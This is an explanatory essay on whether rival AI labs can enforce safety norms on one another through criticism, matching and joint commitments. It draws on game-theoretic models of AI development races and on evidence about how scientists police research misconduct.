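# Peer pressure between rival AI labs as a way of enforcing safety

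## What does it mean for one AI lab to enforce safety on another?

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak of OpenAI, another rival, used the words "completely irresponsible" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*).

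Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has any authority over xAI. By criticizing the omission publicly, their researchers could only make it more embarrassing, and perhaps more expensive. Peer pressure between AI labs includes this kind of criticism and quieter influences, such as one company copying another's safeguards. "Enforcement" is a strong word for any of these. Peer pressure enforces a practice only when a lab would rather drop it, could lawfully do so, and keeps it because of what its rivals do or might do. A lab that publishes test results because it wants to doesn't meet this definition.

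### Labs, norms and sanctions

A frontier lab is a company that builds some of the most capable AI models. A safety norm is a practice that such labs expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. Publishing a system card (or "model card") became a norm gradually. In July 2023, several leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on their most powerful new models. xAI was not among them, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed a similar promise to disclose its models' capabilities and how it assesses their risks. By the time xAI released Grok 4, most leading labs published some kind of report, though Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their system cards.

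Another norm is that a lab should publish a frontier safety framework, a policy saying which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the lab must add filters against such requests and guard the model more closely against theft. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that all 12 frameworks described safeguards on release, while eight set conditions under which the company would halt development.

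An informal sanction is a cost that others impose on a norm-breaker without legal authority, such as public criticism, lost recruits or lost customers.

### Criticism, matching and joint commitments

The most visible form of pressure is public criticism, in which someone at one lab says that another has fallen short on safety. The Grok 4 episode is a clear example.

In matching, one lab adopts a practice or makes a pledge because a rival has done so, and neither lab has to say anything to the other. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) credits it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. Pledges can spread in the same way. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower AI development, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him, though The Business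 Times reported that it was unclear how far the companies would go (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026). Timing alone is weak evidence of matching, since two labs may be reacting to the same government or the same alarming test result. Matching can also weaken safety, as when a lab drops a safeguard because a rival has dropped it.

In a joint commitment, several labs make the same promise at once. At Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, listed six signatories that had still not published one by late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The commitment carried no penalty for failing to publish, but it gave critics a text to cite, which they lack when a norm is only customary.

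Under legal regulation, a developer that breaks the rules answers to the state rather than to its competitors. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists further duties to publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so peer pressure is no longer the only thing behind some of these practices. Much still remains outside the law. The act requires developers to describe the danger thresholds they use but lets them choose those thresholds, so rivals can still press one another on how strict they are.

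Outside groups also publish scorecards. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic scored highest with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A scorecard is not peer pressure, because the graders do not compete with the companies they grade. But companies can cite the grades when they criticize a rival, and an independent panel's F is more believable than a competitor's opinion alone.

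### How disapproval can cost a lab anything

A hostile post from a competitor's employee takes nothing from a lab directly. It has to reach somebody who can.

Researchers choosing where to work are one such group. People who can build frontier models are scarce and several labs want them, so a lab with a reputation for carelessness could lose recruits to its rivals. The threat works only if some lab looks more careful than the rest, because a researcher who thinks every lab is reckless gives none of them a reason to outdo the others. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic and then left the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

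Business customers are worth more to labs, but it is less certain that they will help enforce safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the standard view that buyers pay less for products they know to be unsafe, but add that buyers of AI seldom know. A rival's experts can partly inform them by explaining what a lab has failed to test. But many of the worst harms would fall on people who never bought the product. A hospital, for example, cares a great deal whether a model invents drug doses, but has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger culture a pathogen.

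The commercial evidence is mixed, and customers can punish restraint as well as carelessness. Fortune reported that Anthropic, which markets itself as the cautious lab, had by some metrics pulled ahead of OpenAI and Google in business use, but that does not show that customers chose it for its caution. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

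Investors have a motive to listen if they expect carelessness to lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales, but there is little evidence that they do. Askell and colleagues mention investors only in passing, among the people in and around a company who care how its products affect the world.

The press mostly helps by spreading a complaint to a wider audience. Marks and Barak posted their criticisms on social media, and reporters wrote articles about them. One reporter asked xAI about the missing card and got no answer. Researchers at rival labs are useful to journalists because they know what a release normally includes and can point out what is missing.

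Legislators can turn one lab's voluntary practice into a legal duty for rivals that haven't adopted it. Anthropic says that its framework and others like it helped inform rules in California, New York and the European Union, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, also describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation. The eventual sanction is legal, but the prospect of it can lead a lab to adopt the practice earlier. Legislators also have some reason to be suspicious when a company recommends a rule it already meets, because the rule would burden its competitors.

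A lab's own employees can also put pressure on it. If a rival publishes its test results and stays in business, employees who want their lab to do the same can point to the rival as proof that it is possible. They can also sign petitions, as more than 1,000 AI workers did in a 2026 appeal to the US government, or resign publicly. But it is hard to tell whether a resignation is meant as a sanction. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not say why he was leaving (CNN, 2026). Two co-founders quit xAI the same week, but they may have left because it was merging with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

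### Five conditions

For any of this to hold a lab to a practice it would rather abandon, five things seem to be necessary.

1. The norm is clear. Anyone can tell whether a lab has published a system card with its model. "Test adequately" is much harder to apply. Anthropic found that even its own written danger thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because models came close to them without clearly crossing.
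2. Others can see the conduct. A missing document is visible from outside; a skipped test is not. Companies can be uneven in carrying out the frameworks they publish, as Australia’s Department of Industry notes in its *Second key update* (2025).
3. Somebody is willing to object. Barak prefaced his criticism by saying that he had not wanted to post about Grok's safety, since he works at a competitor.
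4. The cost of breaking the norm outweighs the gain. The gain can be large. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and kept them from general release until June, while it strengthened safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei reckons that this probably gave up much of a lead of several months. A lab weighing the same choice has to set months of advantage against some bad publicity.
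5. The offender can regain good standing. If critics will go on treating a lab as reckless after it has published the missing report, they have removed one of its reasons to publish.

The list is demanding, and a norm may meet only some of the conditions. The rule about system cards does well on the first two but could still fail the fourth.

### The race to the top

Much of Anthropic's public case for existing is that peer pressure can work by example. One of the company values in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* is to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The phrase inverts the "race to the bottom", in which each company weakens its safeguards to keep up with the others. In Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei also argues that the way his company competes in the market can start the race to the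 top.

According to the thesis, when a lab adopts a costly safeguard and still succeeds commercially, its rivals can no longer claim that the safeguard would ruin them. Their recruits, customers and employees begin to ask for it, and the rivals adopt it. Over time it becomes an industry standard, and perhaps law. Amodei restated the argument in October 2026, adding that it works only if the first lab is at the frontier, since rivals are unlikely to copy a company that has fallen behind.

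The thesis is weakest on that last requirement. A lab that must stay at the frontier to have influence can adopt only the safeguards that let it stay there, and its presence adds to the competitive pressure on every other lab. Anthropic has conceded part of this, reporting that it could put its present safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that those it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

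### Safety as a collective-action problem

In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, explained why a lab might cut corners even if it would prefer a careful industry. If finishing first is worth more than finishing second, a lab may spend less on safety to speed up. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut back too. They all end up in roughly the same relative positions, but with riskier systems. This is a collective-action problem because each lab does better by being careless, given what it expects of the others, even though all would be better off if all were careful.

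"Cooperating" in this analysis means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. The companies go on competing in everything else. Take two labs and call the first lab's payoffs *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if both are careless. If it puts the probability that the other will be careful at *p*, then care is the better choice when

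*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Five factors, one for each letter, make this more likely to hold. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain summary of the paper, illustrates them mostly with examples from other industries.

| Factor | Change in the formula | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Labs disclose what they spend on safety |
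| Shared upside | *a* rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms meet to trade methods |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | A maker of lead-free electronics loses little to one that still uses lead, because the EU market is closed to the latter |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits few devices |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | After the Three Mile Island accident the whole nuclear industry had trust to lose |

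Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10, *b* 0, *c* 12 and *d* 4. Carelessness is then the better choice whatever the other lab does, so trust makes no difference. If a careful lab's criticism takes 5 points from a careless rival, *c* falls to 7, and care becomes the better choice for a lab that thinks the other is more than about 57 percent likely to be careful. The sanction doesn't guarantee care, but it makes trust matter. A sanction of 1 point would be too small, because *c* would still be higher than *a*, which illustrates the fourth condition.

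Different forms of pressure change different variables. Criticism lowers *c*. Joint commitments and visible matching raise *p*, if labs believe them. The race to the top is largely a claim about *b*, namely that being careful alone is less of a disadvantage than rivals fear. Askell and colleagues favour working on several variables at once. One of the strategies in OpenAI's summary is to praise companies that meet safety standards and criticise those that do not.

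They acknowledge that the model leaves out degrees of caution, unintentional carelessness, and vague agreements that may have no "bright line" between keeping and breaking them. They also assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which some industries lack. Labs that interact repeatedly can reward care and retaliate against its absence, and some forgiveness stops a single misunderstanding from starting a spiral of distrust. If AI advances so fast that one lead could settle the contest, the situation is closer to a game played once, and the threat of a rival's later disapproval loses most of its force. The formula also assumes that the 5-point sanction has no downside for the lab that imposes it, although criticising a competitor does have drawbacks.

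## When is it worth a lab's while to punish a careless rival?

In an example with invented numbers, skipping a safety step is worth 100 to a lab, and outsiders notice the omission with probability 0.3. A sanction of 100 would not deter the lab, because the lab would escape it seven times out of ten. The sanction must exceed 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333, for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. But if rivals who notice the omission speak out only half the time, the chance of a sanction falls to 0.15, and the sanction needed to deter the lab doubles to about 667.

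Whether the rivals speak out depends on a separate calculation. Say the lab has four rivals, each of which gains 40 if the norm holds. A rival that speaks out loses 6 and raises the chance of compliance by 0.1. Its expected gain is 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is less than 6, so each rival stays silent, even though a single complaint would give the four of them a combined expected gain of 16.

The four rivals all keep the norm, but each leaves the others with the burden of punishing the lab that breaks it. Economists call this second-order free riding.

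With these numbers, a rival would complain if it had more than 60 at stake, or if its complaint raised the chance of compliance by more than 0.15. If the four rivals could split the loss from complaining equally, each would lose 1.5 for an expected gain of 4. A complaint may also bring a rival benefits it doesn't have to share, such as the careless lab's customers, though a critic with that motive is less believable.

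### The race game

The example takes the gain from carelessness as given. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have built a family of models in which the race itself produces that gain. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic game.

Two teams compete to dominate an area of AI, which takes *W* rounds of development at speed 1. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions (SAFE) or skips them (UNSAFE). SAFE costs *c* and moves the team forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, *s*, so a team that always plays UNSAFE needs only *W*/*s* rounds. Each round, the teams also share *b* in product revenue in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a large prize, *B*, which the teams split if they tie.

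Unsafe play is faster but carries two risks. With probability *r*, a disaster wipes out everything an always-unsafe team has earned; a team that takes precautions half the time runs half that risk. Others may also find out in any round that a team is being unsafe, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing that round.

In most of their examples, Han and colleagues set *c* at 1, *b* at 4 and *s* at 1.5, with a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds. If we ignore detection and set the disaster risk at 0.6, a team's average payoff per round is as follows.

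| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Two safe teams tie, so each gets half the prize, or 50 a round, plus 1 from sales after paying for precautions. A safe team facing an unsafe one loses the race and earns only its small share of sales. The unsafe team wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which with sales would be worth about 152 a round, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping this. Two unsafe teams would each average 77 a round, or 31 after allowing for the same risk.

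In the earlier cooperation formula, these payoffs are *a* = 51, *b* = 0.6, *c* = 61 and *d* = 31. Each team does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up with 31 when they could have had 51 if both had been safe.

More generally, when the prize is large and close, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But safe play spreads only if it can also hold its own against unsafe play. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is doing well. Safe play has the advantage if it earns more against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires

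*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The 3 appears because an unsafe team's shares of the prize against the two kinds of opponent add up to three times a safe team's. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, for a total of three halves. A safe team gets half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of one half.

With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds for the risk of disaster are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where safety is better for the teams collectively but unsafe play wins. Above 0.78, fear of disaster is enough to keep teams safe. Below 0.33, in the "innovation zone", the teams are better off taking the risk. Near the top of the dilemma zone, teams are unsafe mostly because they mistrust each other. At a risk of 0.7, a team that knows its rival is safe earns 51 by being safe too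 and 46 by being unsafe. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it earns an average of 26 by being safe and 34 by being unsafe.

Exposure hardly changes this when the prize is near. Losing a round's sales matters little to an unsafe team when the prize is worth 150 a round to it, and making the penalty last several rounds doesn't change the result. Matching the opponent's moves also fails, because a team that starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move falls behind in the first round, and an unsafe opponent that keeps going at the same speed still finishes first.

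In a very long race, by contrast, sales matter more than the distant prize, so a good chance of exposure keeps most teams acting safely. Matching also works much better, because there is time to retaliate. With the same costs and no chance of exposure, unconditional safety prevails over unsafe play only if the disaster risk is above about 0.64, while matching prevails if it is above 0.25.

### Slowing a careless rival down

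In a short race, then, a sanction has to affect speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a punishing strategy that does this. A punishing team always plays SAFE. If its opponent was unsafe in the previous round, the team slows that opponent by a fixed amount but also slows itself. The paper's real-world equivalents include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to collaborate with the offender.

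Suppose the punishment cuts both teams' speed by at least 1.5, which stops the unsafe team. The race never ends and nobody wins the prize. The punisher earns −1 a round, because its precautions still reduce its payoff, and the unsafe team earns nothing. The careful team was going to lose anyway, so punishing lowers its payoff by only 1.6 a round, from 0.6 to −1, while lowering its opponent's by 61. If the prize is big enough, punishment this strong lets punishing teams prevail over unsafe ones throughout the dilemma zone. A milder punishment that cuts both speeds by 0.75 lowers the upper threshold only from 0.78 to about 0.67.

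In most models of cooperation, by contrast, punishment works only when it harms the punisher much less than the target. The result differs here because the winner takes the whole prize. That assumption is also a reason for caution, since a lab that expected to profit from finishing second would have a good deal to lose by wrecking the race.

Punishing teams also have trouble lasting. Once the unsafe teams have gone, a punisher earns the same as a safe team that never punishes, so the punishers can dwindle by chance. Unsafe teams then spread among the remaining safe ones. Where punishment works, the population tends to cycle from unsafe to punishing, then to safe but not punishing, then back to unsafe. This is second-order free riding again, although no team in the model decides to leave the punishing to others.

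Punishment can also drive out unsafe play when the teams would be better off with it. A punisher that can slow its rival a lot while hardly slowing itself becomes the faster team and wins the prize, so it gains from punishing even in the innovation zone. At a disaster risk of 0.1, two unsafe teams average a payoff of 69 a round and two safe teams average 51, so punishers who drive out unsafe play lower the teams' average payoff. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

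But the "welfare" in that comparison includes only the teams' own earnings, so an outcome that is best for two developers could still be bad for people exposed to their products. A punisher that profits by overtaking its target also looks a lot like a lab that complains about a rival's safety for commercial reasons. The model includes only interventions by safe teams against unsafe ones, though the paper notes that real competitors might use cyberattacks or other interference against each other for worse reasons.

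Han and colleagues also tried rewards. A rewarding team slows itself down to speed up any opponent that played safe, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. A safe team that accepts this help without returning it always does better than one that gives it, so rewarding teams stay rare. Even so, they help safe teams replace unsafe ones, provided the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. In one run with a disaster risk of 0.75, a reward that slowed the giver by 1.5 and sped up the recipient by 3 left less unsafe play than a punishment of the same size. Across most of the dilemma zone, however, punishment did as well or better. The researchers favour rewards when nobody knows how risky the technology is, because rewards don't suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

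### Punishing only broken promises

One way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only teams that break a promise to be safe, and leave alone those that take risks openly. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before the race starts, two teams can agree to play SAFE. Making the agreement slightly reduces payoffs, and it holds only if both teams accept. Each team follows one of five strategies, which are given plainer names here.

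| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe under an agreement, and slows a partner that breaks it; unsafe without one |
| Silent signer | Yes | Safe under an agreement, but never punishes; unsafe without one |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Lone safe team | No | Always safe |

The paper describes the silent signer as a second-order free rider.

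Open risk-takers dominated when the disaster risk was low, punishers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and lone safe teams when the risk was high. These outcomes were close to the best ones for the teams at each level of risk. Cheats survived when punishing hurt the punisher as much as it hurt them. Punishers beat open risk-takers partly because they are careful only if the other team signs the agreement, so a team that won't sign races an equally fast opponent. However, results were similar in a variant where the signers stayed safe even without an agreement.

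Han and colleagues then replaced the punishers with an outside institution, such as the European Union, that slows any team caught breaking its promise. Much as with peer punishment, unsafe play fell in the dilemma zone and there was no over-regulation at low risk, although halving the penalty made the fall in unsafe play smaller. An institution that punished all unsafe play, whether or not the team had made a promise, over-regulated just as peers did.

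This similarity shows less than it might seem to, because the institution in the model never fails to act and its costs don't appear, so second-order free riding can't arise. The comparison suggests that it matters little who punishes, as long as somebody reliably does, and in the example of the four silent rivals nobody does. The model's result also depends on a penalty, and the labs' promises at Seoul carried none. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a violator's public reputation as one possible penalty, and legal contracts to make the promises binding.

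### More competitors, more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

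The model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm can expect to profit from reaching AGI, but above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this adds to the danger depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. With few firms, some of the extra resources can go into safety.

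Peer pressure works less well when many labs compete. Having more rivals raises the gain from cutting corners, so a sanction that deterred a lab with one rival may be too small when it has five. It also shrinks each safe lab's reward for exposing a careless one. With the race game's usual numbers, a safe team whose only opponent is caught takes all of that round's sales and earns 2.4 more than it otherwise would have. If one of five teams is careless and gets caught, the four safe ones share its lost sales and gain about 0.27 each.

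UChicago Harris also reports, more hopefully, that a firm which can convincingly commit to moving cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, creating a race to the top. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals don't always slow down. In his model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When three evenly matched labs race and one holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for commercial leadership is more than three times what each lab would keep regardless of who leads. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

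Gan's illustrative figures show how much could depend on binding every lab to a common rule. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming work to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research effort stretches this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 percent. Restraint by one lab achieves only part of that, since the two labs still racing take about 28 months, with a 53 percent risk. Four racing labs take less than 15 months, with an 81 percent risk.

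Another of his results matters for choosing what peer pressure should target, because a faster race can undo some of the benefit of a safety research norm even when every lab follows it. When he raised the share of computing power that every lab devoted to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs also put more into capabilities, and the risk fell only to 54 percent.

### How well the assumptions fit real labs

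The basic game has two teams, but frontier AI has more. In a race among five, the dilemma zone widens from 0.33–0.78 to 0.33–0.94, because it takes only one unsafe team to win the prize. The simulations also let every team meet every other on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places the teams in networks. Grids in which each team had the same number of neighbours gave almost the same results as the original set-up. Networks with a few highly connected teams and many peripheral ones had much less unsafe play, which suggests that pressure on a few influential teams could greatly reduce it. But those networks had about a thousand members, and a handful of frontier labs that nearly all compete directly with each other are more like the original set-up.

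A harder problem is that labs don't know whether they are in a short race or a long one. The 2020 and 2021 papers on punishment deal with a short race that has a large prize at the end, and the earlier paper found that what works in a short race differs from what works in a long one. If the end is near, only sanctions that slow a lab down will matter, such as the loss of researchers it can't replace. Losing customers would matter mainly if it left the lab unable to pay for computing power. If the race is long, losing customers could be enough by itself. Two labs with different forecasts may therefore disagree about whether a sanction is worth imposing, even if they agree about the offence.

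Punishers in the Han models also always know whether their opponent took precautions in the last round, which is unrealistic because much of what a real lab does is hidden from its competitors. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied how hidden progress affects restraint between two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If one firm stops holding back, the other punishes it by going back to racing at full speed.

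If the danger is low, the two firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is intermediate, they may end up either racing or holding back together. If it is high, they can sustain a slowdown but not an all-out race. When each firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, a slowdown at intermediate danger survives only if the delay before a rival sees that progress is short enough, because a cheating firm uses the delay to build a lead that its rival can never close. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a lab's internal progress could shorten the delay.

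Returning to racing has a great advantage over complaining publicly because it requires no public spirit. When danger is intermediate, racing is the injured firm's best reply, so the threat is believable and there is no second-order free riding. But racing brings back the danger that the slowdown was meant to prevent, and in an industry of several labs it would punish the careful ones too. It also does not help a firm that starts slowing down alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slowed down for a while as its rival raced on earned about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing.

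The target of a sanction can also retaliate, which the punished teams in the Han models never do. In the opening example, a one-in-two chance of losing 24 to a reprisal would raise the speaker's expected loss from 6 to 18. All four rivals together would gain only 16, so even a perfectly public-spirited group would keep quiet.

The basic race game also assumes that disaster strikes only the unsafe team, which matters less than it might seem. When Han and colleagues made the safe team suffer too, the thresholds for a short race did not change, because a safe team facing an unsafe one had already lost the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that a catastrophe that hits every player equally does not affect the choice between waiting and deploying, however large it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also share the disaster, yet they hold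 back when the danger is great enough. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a firm can reduce the risk by its own restraint. In their model, a leader that pauses makes the world safer for a time, even if its rival is still catching up.

None of these thresholds is based on data from real labs. Han and colleagues turned to modelling because data on the race were hard to get. Gan takes his 18 months and 75 percent from a published scenario, then sets the strength of competition so that labs race at the speed he has assumed. The results can be sensitive to such choices. If skipping precautions made a team 10 percent faster instead of 50 percent, the dilemma zone in the two-team game would run from a disaster risk of 0.09 to 0.70. At a risk of 0.2, carelessness is good for the teams under the usual numbers, but with the smaller speed gain they would need protection from it.

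## How well do scientists enforce norms on one another?

The race models use assumed numbers, but researchers have measured how scientists police one another. A scientist who drops inconvenient data points usually breaks no law, but colleagues who find out can confront her, report her to her university or stop relying on her work. They also share norms that she has broken. The sociologist Robert Merton set out the classic version of these norms in 1942. Scientists should share their results, judge claims on their merits, put truth ahead of personal gain and subject every claim to scrutiny.

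*Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, a summary by BITSS, a group that promotes research transparency, the survey measured whether respondents agreed with the norms, whether they followed them, and whether they thought other scientists did. Respondents endorsed the norms, but on average they thought other scientists' typical behaviour was closer to the opposite. The results were worse in competitive fields.

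The survey recorded scientists' opinions of their colleagues rather than how those colleagues behaved, so scientists may be too cynical about each other. But low trust discourages cooperation even when the distrust is mistaken, and frontier AI is a very competitive field.

### A quiet word with a colleague

The psychologists Gerald Koocher and Patricia Keith-Spiegel asked NIH-funded researchers what they had done when they learned of a colleague's wrongdoing. In *Peers nip misconduct in the bud* (2010), the pair concluded that an informal intervention can often avert irresponsible behaviour, at less risk than people might fear.

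*Responding to Research Wrongdoing* (Keith-Spiegel, Sieber and Koocher, 2010), a guide for scientists, is based on a survey of 2,599 people. Of these, 84 percent knew of at least one incident of wrongdoing, and together they described 3,527, ranging from invented data to careless supervision. Among those who knew of an incident, 63 percent had intervened, most of them informally, for instance by talking to the person concerned.

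How often intervening worked depends on what counts as success. Keith-Spiegel and her colleagues report that more than two thirds of the outcomes were satisfactory or neutral. But *Scientific Policing's Toughest Weapon*, a press release from Koocher's employer, Simmons College, reports that only about 39 percent of incidents left the intervener satisfied. Just 28 percent of interveners had fully resolved at least one incident.

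Half of the people who intervened suffered no bad consequences, and 10 percent thought their standing at work had risen. A third would act differently if they could do it again, but most of those wished they had been more forceful. Only about a tenth of them would not have intervened.

Another 807 people knew of wrongdoing but never intervened. The most common reason they gave was that it wasn't their problem, usually because they were only remotely involved or somebody else was already dealing with it. Others said that the suspect was their boss, that the evidence was weak or that they feared for their careers. Intervening was safest when the suspect was junior and the evidence was strong. People also found it easier to act against someone they didn't work with closely, probably because they wouldn't have to deal with the aftermath.

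The 63 percent may be too high, because respondents described their own behaviour and people who had done something may have been keener to answer. Fanelli's *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) reviewed five other surveys and found that somebody had acted in only about half of the suspected cases. None of the five asked whether the action worked. In one, a US Office of Research Integrity survey of 2,212 scientists, respondents reported about 24 percent of the cases they saw and someone else reported another 33 percent, which leaves more than 40 percent unreported.

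### What exposure costs

A journal that retracts a paper is telling readers not to rely on it. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) used retractions to estimate how exposure affects the rest of a scientist's reputation.

One study took 667 retracted papers from the Web of Science, a large database of research articles, and traced 45,039 earlier papers by the same authors, none of them retracted. It matched these earlier papers with others from the same field and year that had been cited at almost the same rate before the retraction. Any gap in citations that opened afterward was an estimate of the retraction's effect. The study excluded authors with several retractions so that the estimate would reflect the effect of a single one.

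| Citations compared with similar papers | Authors reported the error themselves | Authors did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| To the retracted paper, five or more years later | Down 86.2% | Down 81.5% |
| To the authors' earlier papers, in the first two years | No significant loss | Down 4.7% |
| To the authors' earlier papers, five or more years later | No significant loss | Down 12.5% |

After a retraction, each of an author's earlier papers lost few citations, but the average author had about 26 earlier papers. Together, those papers lost 2.36 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.88 the retracted paper lost. The losses extended to papers published up to ten years before the retraction.

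Authors who reported their own errors escaped these consequences, but only 22 percent of retractions in the database were self-reported. Lu and colleagues suggest that readers may reward honesty, or that self-reported errors may be more innocent. The data can't separate the two explanations, so the result does not prove that a fraudster could save his reputation by confessing.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared faculty members who had a paper retracted with similar colleagues who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier work fell by about 10 percent. Eminent scientists lost more than obscure ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but status made no difference after an honest mistake. A later study of clinical trials, *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*,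 cites a loss of 20 percent where misconduct was involved. It also found that among authors with many retractions who were top-cited over their careers, only a minority were still top-cited in the latest year.

Lu and colleagues call their results consistent with "an informal policing mechanism". Azoulay and his co-authors offer a less moral explanation, that readers learn an author's work was probably weaker than they had thought and adjust. The difference matters for enforcement because a scientist who avoids citing a doubtful paper to protect her own work gives up nothing. Thousands of readers can therefore impose this sanction without taking a personal risk, and it does not suffer from second-order free riding.

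Somebody still has to expose the error and the journal has to act, and neither is assured. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor's account, cites a 2023 analysis of more than 17,000 papers that readers had flagged on PubPeer, a website for criticising published research. Only 21.5 percent of those papers had been corrected.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some attendees at a 1973 conference worried that bacteria carrying this "recombinant" DNA might escape and spread among people, animals or plants, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and the virologist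 David Baltimore.

Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to join the signatories in putting off certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the danger. These were mainly experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or put DNA from animal viruses into them. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, the first of its kind in science.

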